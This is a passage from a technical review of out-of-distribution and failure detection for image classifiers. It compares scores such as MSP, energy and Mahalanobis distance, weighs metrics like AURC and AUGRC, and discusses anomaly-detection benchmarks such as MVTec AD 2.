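Yang and colleagues measured the first probability, for correctly classified images, at 86.9% with MSP and 86.3% with the largest logit. The second, for misclassified images, was 54.7% with MSP and 61.8% with the largest logit. If the network is 76% accurate, switching to the largest logit lowers the overall probability by about 0.5 points through the correctly classified images and raises it by 1.7 through the misclassified ones, so all of the improvement comes from accepting ID images that the network got wrong.

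That is an improvement for someone who wants to collect pictures of new classes, because a misclassified cat isn't a new class, but it is a loss for someone who wants to stop wrong answers. The largest logit ranks a correctly classified ImageNet image above a misclassified one 77.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for MSP. MSP was the best of the nine detectors in all five of their tests on finding wrong answers.

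### When shifted images must be accepted

OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks test whether detectors tolerate shifted images of known classes by counting those images as in-distribution (ID). For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add three sets of shifted images to the 45,000 ordinary ID images: 10,000 corrupted pictures from ImageNet-C, the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R, and the 10,000 newly collected photographs of the same classes in ImageNet-V2. The OOD sets stay the same.

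Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. The shifted images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images, so we can calculate each detector's score on the shifted images alone from its two published figures. The last column gives this value.

| Detector | Ordinary ID images | Ordinary and shifted | Shifted only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 50 |
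| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60 |

SHE compares an image's features with stored features from the training set, and GradNorm uses the network's gradients. On the shifted images, MSP does slightly worse than guessing, which agrees with the results on ImageNet-R above. The score of MOS, which trains the network with a two-level hierarchy of classes, drops least. Zhang and colleagues recommend MOS as a baseline for this setting, although it scores more than three points below MSP on ordinary images.

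Training on varied images helps more. SHE reaches 69.66% on a network trained with AugMix, the best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for full-spectrum detection on ImageNet-1K. Methods that reshape a network's activations have made less difference since then. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a new one and finds that it performs about as well as other methods on the full-spectrum benchmarks, though a version of the older ASH still does better.

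Models trained on images and text have improved the results much more. *ClusterMine* (2025) tested a large CLIP model with only sketches, or only ImageNet-R, as the ID images. Against ImageNet-OOD, MCM, a CLIP version of MSP, had an AUROC of 85.8% for sketches and 78.8% for ImageNet-R. NegLabel reached 89.5% and 87.7%. The best of the nine detectors on convolutional networks had scored 46.4% and 48.0% on the same comparisons. CLIP's training data probably contains many drawings and paintings, so sketches and ImageNet-R may hardly be a distribution shift for it. Setting a threshold also remains difficult. With ImageNet-R as the ID images, NegLabel's FPR@95 averaged 41% over six OOD sets.

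### Is a flag on a shifted image a fault?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector should not flag images of familiar classes for covariate shift, such as blur. A person who sorts dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and a system that withholds its answer on flagged images loses answers that would have been right. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that a detector should notice covariate shift because it can make a network's answers unreliable. The paper therefore ranks OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors by how well they flag shifted images.

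The network's accuracy supports the second view. ResNet-50 is right on 76.18% of the ordinary images but only 54.35% of the enlarged set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. Most of the shifted images that a detector flags would therefore be ones the network got wrong. But detectors reject many right answers too. Yang and colleagues found that, at the thresholds that reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 42% of the ImageNet-R images that the network had classified correctly, while energy rejected 61% and nearest-neighbour distance rejected 83%.

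How useful a score looks depends on the task. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD together, MSP has an AUROC of 48.0% for finding new classes and 76.1% for finding wrong answers. Energy has 38.9% and 66.4%. A low MSP on a painting is a reasonable warning that the answer may be wrong, but a poor sign that the object belongs to a new class. The warning is useful to an operator who has a person check flagged images, but an operator who collects those images as possible new classes will mostly get familiar objects in unusual styles.

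### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues think that the trouble goes deeper than the test images. The version of their work that appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, is explicitly a position paper, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), and its title limits the charge to supervised classifiers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes. A network that tells cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes both from an airplane.
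2. Feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure whether an image's features are unusual. An OOD image can have ordinary features if the network never learned the ones that set it apart.
3. Logit-based scores, such as MSP, measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. That can happen with an ambiguous ID image, and it need not happen with an OOD image.
4. Neither quantity is the probability that the image came from a different distribution, so some errors will remain however carefully researchers refine the scores.

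For the first two steps, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of the test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning anything that separates cats from dogs.

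To see how much information larger networks hold, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. On four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. Features that carry no useful information about a given OOD set also make detection worse. When they kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for that set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. This selection requires OOD images, and it doesn't transfer, since the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

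The several examples behind the third step are not equally strong. Images that human annotators had given more than one ImageNet label are clearly ID, but logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Li and colleagues also report near-chance detection of the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, an ImageNet class, in many of those pictures. The language example from Li and colleagues has a similar weakness. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the examples in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model was right to accept them by the label rule.

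Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies. One is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though inputs from new classes can still appear. In a test with three known classes, more ID data made detection worse, until it approached that of an ordinary network. Another is outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs.

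### How far the argument reaches

Post-hoc detectors exceed 95% AUROC on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, which suggests they measure something relevant. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well. Their argument requires only that this isn't guaranteed. How well the detectors do depends on what the network has to learn to predict its labels. Telling 1,000 classes apart takes many features, and some of them will also make a texture or a wildflower look unusual. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is close to the worst case. Long and colleagues' dog-breed experiment supports this reading, since new breeds were almost undetectable for a network trained with a single "dog" class but not for one trained to tell breeds apart.

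DINOv2 is a harder test because it learns from images without labels, so its features aren't limited to those that separate the ID classes. Zhang and colleagues added a linear classifier to it and compared it with an ordinary classifier of the same design. DINOv2 did better at classification and in every detection setting. In Li and colleagues' own results with MSP on ImageNet-OOD, FPR@95 falls from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. The oracle's error on that model is still above 5%, and the best detector does much worse than the oracle.

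These gains fit the first step of the argument, because they come from features that ImageNet's labels did not require. They also make the argument less important in practice. If the oracle's error is only slightly above 5%, most of the necessary information is present, and the remaining problem is how to use it without seeing OOD images. This is still difficult for the hardest images, such as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested seven logit-based detectors on these images with eight vision-language models. GL-MCM, which also scores separate patches of the image, was the best detector for four of the models, which suggests that a summary of the whole image leaves out useful evidence.

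The oracle's error is also an uncertain estimate of the irreducible error. It may be too high, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary in the same feature space might separate images that it cannot. It may also be too low, because the oracle, like Long and colleagues' linear classifier on SSB-hard, can learn what is peculiar to one collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines this second problem in detectors fitted on OOD data by testing them on an OOD dataset not used in the fitting, and it attributes an inflated gain to the identity of the datasets.

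In the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independent researcher Balachandran (2026) responds more sympathetically, describing his findings and those of Li and colleagues as reinforcing each other. He measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a collection of scanned documents, but the supposedly new class, memos, had been in the training data. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

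That failure came from a mistake in the benchmark, and correcting the mistake fixed it. But a gap of the kind Li and colleagues describe remained in 19 corrected tests. A linear classifier that had seen labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors without such examples did worse. The gap was about seven points for the memos but much larger for messages about Mac hardware in a newsgroup collection, where the supervised classifier scored 0.88 and the other detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

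### Why density models do not escape

A generative model seems to avoid the problem, because it learns the distribution of the ID images and needs no class labels. An engineer could flag any image to which the model assigns a low probability density. Li and colleagues object that this is still a different quantity from the one needed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

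where π is the share of OOD inputs. A density model estimates only p_ID. Ranking inputs by p_ID alone gives the right order if p_OOD is constant, meaning that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. Even that assumption depends on how the data are recorded. Inputs spread evenly over brightness are not spread evenly over the logarithm of brightness, so a change of scale can change which image has the lower density. The ratio of the two densities stays the same.

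Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of OOD density to ID density grows with x, so the best rule is to flag large values, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. A detector that flags low values of the true ID density also flags very negative x, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean far below zero matches the best rule, because its density falls as x increases. But if the OOD mean were −2, the wrong model would score 7.9%, while the true density would still score 85.5%. An accurate density is therefore a sensible choice when the location of the OOD inputs is unknown, though it is not the best choice for any particular location.

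In many dimensions, an accurate density can fail completely at detecting OOD points. Suppose each of d coordinates of the ID data is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, and a typical ID point has ‖x‖² close to d. If the OOD coordinates are also normal with mean 0 but have variance 1/4, ‖x‖² is close to d/4 for a typical OOD point, and its log density is higher by about 3d/8. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, the difference would be about 1,150. Even a perfect model would assign almost every OOD point a higher density than almost every ID point.

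Real models also show this reversal. Li and colleagues cite Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, for finding higher likelihoods on OOD images than on ID ones. One explanation for the reversal in normalizing flows, a type of generative model, is that they respond more to correlations between neighbouring pixels than to the objects shown. A possible repair is to test for typicality by checking whether a property of the input has its usual value. In the example above, the norm ‖x‖ would distinguish the OOD points, but the average of the coordinates would not, since it is close to zero for both kinds of point, so someone still has to choose the right property. Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021) examine the limits of such repairs.

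Modelling the ID data better does not reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the feature space of a ResNet-50, as detectors based on Mahalanobis distance do. As they replaced the measured covariance step by step with the identity matrix, the model fit the ID data progressively worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It had never trained on textures but could often reconstruct noisy ones accurately, which made the reconstruction error too low to identify them as OOD.

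### What any detector has to assume

Some of these failures would affect any method that learns from ID data alone. Suppose a detector accepts a region that contains 95% of the ID probability. If nothing restricts the OOD distribution, all of it may lie inside that region, which makes FPR@95 100%. Overlap between the two distributions also limits performance. In the example with means 0 and 2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 92.1%, even one that knows both densities exactly.

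The definition in OpenOOD v1.5 excludes substantial overlap, which removes the second limit. The first remains in practice, because a finite number of ID images doesn't determine which other parts of the input space also belong to the ID distribution. Any guarantee therefore requires restricting the possible OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues (2022) formally study the conditions under which OOD detection is learnable.

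A benchmark imposes such a restriction through its list of test sets. An engineer can do the same by adding an "anything else" class and training the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that learned two ID classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The approach works if the examples represent the inputs the system will encounter. Li and colleagues consider that unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

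## Does a better detection score mean fewer undetected errors?

A better detection score doesn't always mean fewer undetected errors, because an OOD detector isn't designed to flag mistakes on familiar inputs. Suppose a system receives 900 ID inputs and 100 inputs from new classes. The network classifies 80% of the ID inputs correctly, so it makes 180 errors on those and another 100 on the new classes. A perfect OOD detector flags only the 100 new-class inputs, leaving 180 errors undetected. A second monitor flags 150 of the ID errors but only 50 of the new-class inputs, leaving 80 errors undetected despite being worse at OOD detection.

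| Monitor | Flagged | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |
| Perfect OOD detector | 100 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Second monitor | 200 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Both together | 250 | 750 | 30 | 4% |

The second monitor would score poorly on a detection benchmark. It misses half of the OOD inputs, and the 150 errors it catches count as false alarms because those inputs are ID. Yet the error rate among the answers it accepts is half that of the first monitor.

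Which monitor is safer depends on how common new-class inputs are. If they made up 250 of the 1,000 inputs and the second monitor still caught the same share of each kind of error, each monitor would accept 750 inputs and let through 150 errors. With more than 250, the perfect OOD detector would be safer.

### Errors that a perfect detector lets through

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. They regard OOD detection as an unnecessary proxy for this task, since anyone with a labelled test set can count the network's errors directly.

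The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. Testing each pairing on a ResNet and a DenseNet gave 54 scenarios.

Guérin and colleagues used the ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and find out how much safety it would provide. On new classes, every flag was justified, because the network cannot classify these inputs correctly. But the detector's median recall, the share of the network's errors that it flagged, was below 93% over the 18 new-class scenarios, even though its AUROC was 100%. The researchers call this a false impression of safety. Recall was lower still on the covariate-shifted and adversarial sets, where the detector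 also rejected many correct answers.

Even 93% may be flattering. On new classes, the recall of a perfect OOD detector depends only on the share of OOD inputs, π, and the network's error rate on ID inputs, e:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

The ResNet was right on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images. In a test with equal numbers of ID and new-class images, a perfect OOD detector would therefore catch 94% of the ResNet's errors. If only one input in a thousand came from a new class, the same detector would catch 1.6% of them.

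For covariate shift, the OOD label is hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 images in steps, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD. A detector that flagged every image at the first step would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in medical segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour. Networks segmented some shifted scans well and failed on several ID ones.

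Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, ReAct combined with each of these, Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which flags an input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. They tested whether each pair of monitors differed consistently across the 54 scenarios, once using the OOD labels and once using the network's errors. The results differed: Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was easier to see for errors. They didn't count how often the best OOD detector was also the best error detector.

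This supports their claim that the best OOD detector is not always the best error detector, but it doesn't show how much worse error detection would be if an engineer chose the wrong one. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, they also used the threshold with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An engineer would need labelled failures to find that threshold.

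Judging monitors by how well they detect the network's errors also suggests leaving misclassified images out of the data used to fit them. Many monitors learn what is normal from the training images, including those the network gets wrong. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

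### Risk, coverage and the softmax baseline

A monitor's threshold λ determines how many inputs it accepts, A(λ), and how many of the accepted answers are wrong, E(λ). For N inputs in total,

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = \frac{A(\lambda)}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\lambda) = \frac{E(\lambda)}{A(\lambda)}$$

The second monitor in the example has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

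*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because it accounts for both the errors a network makes and how well the score finds them. An AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones measures only the second. It can also mislead when a method changes the network, because the new network makes different errors and its score is therefore tested on a different set of errors.

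ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, illustrates the problem. It had a better AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a softmax baseline that used dropout, which disables random parts of the network. But the network with dropout was more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was lower, at 67.0 compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet. (All AURC values here are multiplied by 1,000, except those in the ten-answer example below.)

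Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, has six ID datasets, including tissue images and wildlife photographs. It covers ordinary test images, corrupted images, new classes, and sub-class shift, where a known class includes kinds missing from training, such as a new breed of dog. The table shows the AURC of two scores on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

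| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Sub-class shift | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance is better on two of the three new-class sets and worse everywhere else, especially on sub-class shift. Except on new classes, a softmax baseline (either plain MSP or MSP averaged over 50 dropout passes) was best or close to best on every dataset. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method in their study beat this baseline across a realistic range of failures.

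The conclusion allows for exceptions, such as the tissue images, where ConfidNet beat plain MSP both without shift (5.04 against 10.1) and under sub-class shift (132 against 143). The better of the two baselines also varied, so an engineer would still have to choose between them. With the vision transformer, the AURC on shifted tissue images was 62.5 for plain MSP but 304 for the version with dropout. Later papers sometimes state the result more broadly. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites it as showing that MSP is the best score across many datasets and networks, without mentioning new classes.

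The new-class results also cover fewer kinds of error than the example at the start of this section. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified ID images from those tests to measure only how well a score handled new classes. In the example, this would remove the 180 errors that the perfect OOD detector lets through.

They also found that many earlier comparisons may have put MSP at a disadvantage. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which erases their order. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer, MSP's AUROC for errors was 94.9% at 64-bit precision but 85.9% at the usual 32-bit.

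*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) reports a similar result for ID errors in medical images. None of nine confidence scores consistently beat the softmax baseline on six datasets, and better OOD detection did not necessarily mean better error detection. The ImageNet-OOD results described earlier, where MSP was the best at finding wrong answers, are consistent with this.

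### The flaw in AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If a network's most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and falls only gradually as the monitor accepts more answers, so this single error raises a large part of the curve.

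The effect can reverse a comparison. Suppose two networks each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for errors | 50% | 48% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.242 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.155 |

Network A makes fewer errors and ranks them slightly better, but B has the better AURC. Moving an error from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

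Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs, E(λ)/N, in place of the accepted ones. They call this generalized risk. It is the probability that an input leads to a wrong answer that the monitor accepts, which is 18% for the perfect OOD detector in the first example and 8% for the second monitor. The area under this curve, AUGRC, depends only on the network's accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

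$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{errors}})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Improving either one while the other stays fixed always improves AUGRC. Each place an error moves down the ranking changes AUGRC by the same amount, which is 0.01 in the ten-answer example. Network A therefore has the better score in the last row of the table.

Traub and colleagues recalculated the FD-Shifts results with AUGRC. The top three of the 13 scores changed on five of the six datasets, and the rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, but the four most confident ones caused the main peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images that produced such confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so mistakes in the test labels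 can worsen a network's AURC.

Their criticism applies to the area under the curve, not to selective risk at a chosen threshold. Selective risk measures how often accepted diagnoses are wrong, which a doctor who has received one needs to know. The new rankings alone do not overturn the finding about softmax, because Traub and colleagues examined how the choice of metric changes the order of the methods and did not set out to find the best one. They suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant to an application.

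### Tests from 2026

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts ID errors again in the new-class tests. It mixes ID and OOD images and treats both misclassified ID images and accepted OOD images as failures. The table gives AURC for three single scores, with a transformer for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

| Score | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
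|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241 | 98 | 203 | 368 |
| Energy | 356 | 214 | 206 | 346 |
| ReAct | 291 | 132 | 214 | 336 |

On ImageNet, MSP was the best single score for the near sets and the second best for the far sets. On the far sets of CIFAR-100, ReAct, energy and several other scores beat MSP. These results largely support Jaeger and colleagues. They also show that OOD scores can reduce undetected errors when the unfamiliar images are plainly different and common in the test.

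A network can become more accurate and better at detecting some outliers, and still let through more errors. Training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 77.8% and improved its detection of handwritten digits as OOD. But with MSP as the score, AURC on the mixed near-OOD test worsened from 202 to 258. The best F1 score also fell, from 67.4% to 66.0%, so the weighting in AURC doesn't explain the whole decline.

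Li, Sha and colleagues recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if an OOD score indicates that the input is familiar and MSP is high enough. On ImageNet, using Mahalanobis distance alongside MSP lowered AURC from 241 to 226 on the near sets and from 98 to 77 on the far sets.

Their version of AURC cannot get worse when they add a score, because at each coverage it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test images. They also ran a fairer check, setting the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and then testing on handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% with MSP, 24.9% with ReAct and 26.0% with both. With thresholds chosen on the test set, the pair reached 31.9%. The second score therefore raised F1 by about one point over the better single score, but tuning on the wrong kind of outlier lowered it by about six.

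On the near sets of CIFAR-100, improving the network lowered AURC more than adding a second score did. The best second score lowered it from 202 to 196, while the paper's own training recipe, SURE+, lowered it to 173 with MSP alone. SURE+ also raised accuracy to 81.7%, so part of the improvement came from the network making fewer errors.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a different kind of score, which checks whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. It was worse than MSP at finding errors on unaltered images in every family of networks. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

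Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. If the cat-dog network gives logits of 1 and 5, the margin is 4, and the label can flip only if the changes to the two logits together close that gap. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where Δ is the change in the logits. In the example, Δ must have a length of at least 2.83. Whether a prediction survives therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already provides, and on the size of Δ. Among images with similar margins, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of only 51.5%, so the extra passes added almost nothing.

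The consistency score helped when the original confidence was misleading. It beat the margin at finding errors on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and it separated normal from adversarial images with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for MSP. But the gain under noise did not carry over to other families of shift.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) also found that softmax confidence matched or beat distances between features at finding errors. This is weak support because the study used one ResNet-18, trained once on CIFAR-10, and tested no distribution shift. Results on medical images are less uniform. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no score was best in every setting.

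### When detecting new classes is the right goal

Under both ways of judging a detector, it should reject inputs from new classes, because no ID label is correct for them. The two differ on how it should treat familiar inputs. There are good reasons to keep a separate test for new classes.

A developer can estimate the error rate on ID inputs before deployment, but usually cannot know how many new-class inputs will arrive. With the perfect OOD detector in the first example, the error rate among accepted answers stays at the 20% measured in advance, regardless of the mix. With the second monitor, it is 4% if there are no new-class inputs and 40% if they make up half of all inputs. An operator might reasonably prefer the constant rate, even though it is higher when new-class inputs are rare.

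People who collect images of new classes also need a detector that flags only those images, as do engineers who add classes to a network as they appear (a form of continual learning). All 100 of the perfect OOD detector's flags would be useful to them. Only 50 of the second monitor's 200 flags would be useful, and it would miss half of the new-class images.

Li and colleagues, whose "wrong questions" argument appeared in the previous section, also treat OOD detection as a goal in its own right. On that view, MSP's success at finding errors is no evidence that it recognises new classes.

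Another objection concerns luck. A network may answer correctly on a shifted image that it doesn't really recognise, and a test based on errors then rewards the monitor for accepting the answer. A simple model gives an idea of how often this happens. Suppose a network either recognises an image or guesses evenly among its k classes. If its accuracy is a, the share of images it recognises is

$$s = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

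For the brightest CIFAR-10 images, with ten classes and an accuracy of 37.9%, s is 31%, so only about 7% of the images would be lucky guesses. A cat-dog network with 60% accuracy would recognise 20% of the images and guess another 40% correctly, so two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

The objection is therefore more serious when there are few classes. Even then, a monitor gains little by accepting guesses, because it can't separate the lucky ones from the wrong ones. In the cat-dog case it would accept as many wrong guesses as right ones, and the wrong ones would raise its selective risk. Lucky guesses can still distort the results of a small test, and they give no assurance that the network will keep answering correctly if the shift gets worse.

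OOD labels are also more practical because researchers can use the same ones to test many networks. The airplane remains a new class as long as the network's labels stay the same. When engineers retrain a network, though, its errors change, so they have to measure failure detection again on a new set of failures.

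## How reliable are anomaly detection benchmarks for products, roads and time series?

The monitors in the previous section are meant to catch a classifier's mistakes, but a factory checking bottles for damage often has no classifier to monitor. It has thousands of pictures of good bottles and few of damaged ones, and nobody can list every way a bottle can break. Engineers therefore train a detector on normal examples only and flag whatever departs from them, an approach called one-class learning. PatchCore, for example, stores the features of small patches from pictures of good products. It then scores each patch of a new picture by its distance from the closest stored one, which gives a map of scores over the picture.

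Engineers use anomaly detection to find defects in products, obstacles on roads and faults in machine recordings. In all three fields, the anomaly usually takes up only part of the input, such as a few pixels or a stretch of time. Benchmark designers therefore need a rule for what counts as finding it, and the choice of rule can affect the results as much as the choice of data.

### Defects in factory products

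MVTec, a machine-vision software company, published the dataset MVTec AD in 2019. It covers ten kinds of object and five textures. The paper *MIAD* (2022) reports 3,629 training images, all without defects, and a test set of 467 normal and 1,258 defective images. There are 73 kinds of defect, and annotators outlined every defect pixel by pixel. Since 73% of the test images are defective, precision on this test would greatly overstate precision on a production line, where defects are rare.

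Image-level AUROC measures how often a defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a good one. Pixel-level AUROC does the same for defective and undamaged pixels, and it can be high even when the detector locates the defect poorly. Suppose a scratch covers 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, and each of them scores higher than 99% of the undamaged pixels but lower than the other 1%. Pixel-level AUROC is 99%, but a threshold that covers the whole scratch also flags about 10,000 undamaged pixels, ten times the area of the scratch.

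AU-PRO is a stricter measure. At each threshold, the share of pixels flagged in each defect is averaged over all defects, so a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. AU-PRO is the area under the curve of this average against the share of normal pixels flagged, up to a fixed limit on the latter. With a limit of 5%, only thresholds that flag at most 5% of normal pixels count.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) points out that by 2025 the leading models on MVTec AD often differed by less than one percentage point of AU-PRO. Gaps that small can arise by chance. The paper introduces a dataset of more than 8,000 images of eight harder cases, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects. The methods tested on it stayed below 60% average AU-PRO. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition on the dataset, gives averages of 58.7%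 for EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore with the false-positive rate limited to 5%. On cans and rice, both fell below 30%. Researchers usually set a higher limit for the original dataset, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

MVTec AD 2 also makes tuning on the test labels harder. Researchers receive the labels for one public test set, and an evaluation server scores their results on the rest. The hidden test data shows the same scenes twice. According to *SuperADD* (2026), one version has the same lighting as the training images, and the other mixes familiar and new lighting. This tests covariate shift, since dim light changes how a can looks but doesn't make it defective.

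MSFlow, an established method, lost 51.1% of its AU-PRO under mixed lighting, according to *SuperAD*. Another competition entry, *RoBiS* (2025), had a much smaller drop in pixel-level F1, from 51.00% in regular lighting to 46.52% in mixed lighting. The two results use different metrics, but they suggest that a method can be made much less sensitive to lighting. The average for *RoBiS* also covers a wide range of scores, from 87.46% on fabric to 1.86% on cans. Its image-level F1 on cans was 60.93%, so image-level scores alone would not have shown how badly it located the defects.

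*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests two versions of one model, each trained once, and reports results separately for each lighting condition in the public test set. Underexposure lowered image-level AUROC by 2.6 points for one version and 4.0 for the other, while overexposure changed little. Under another change of lighting, the M=6 version lost 1.7 points of image-level AUROC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO, which measures how well a model locates defects. The M=1 version lost 5.1 and 4.3 points, respectively. Under that lighting, a factory that only rejects bad parts would prefer M=6, while one that needs to locate the defect might prefer M=1.

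### Obstacles on the road

A self-driving car's vision network usually assigns each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road or person. Many networks learn 19 classes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, and none of the 19 covers a crate that has fallen off a truck. A detector must give high anomaly scores to the pixels of such objects. Unlike in the pure one-class set-up, the network learns from class labels, and many methods also train on sample outliers.

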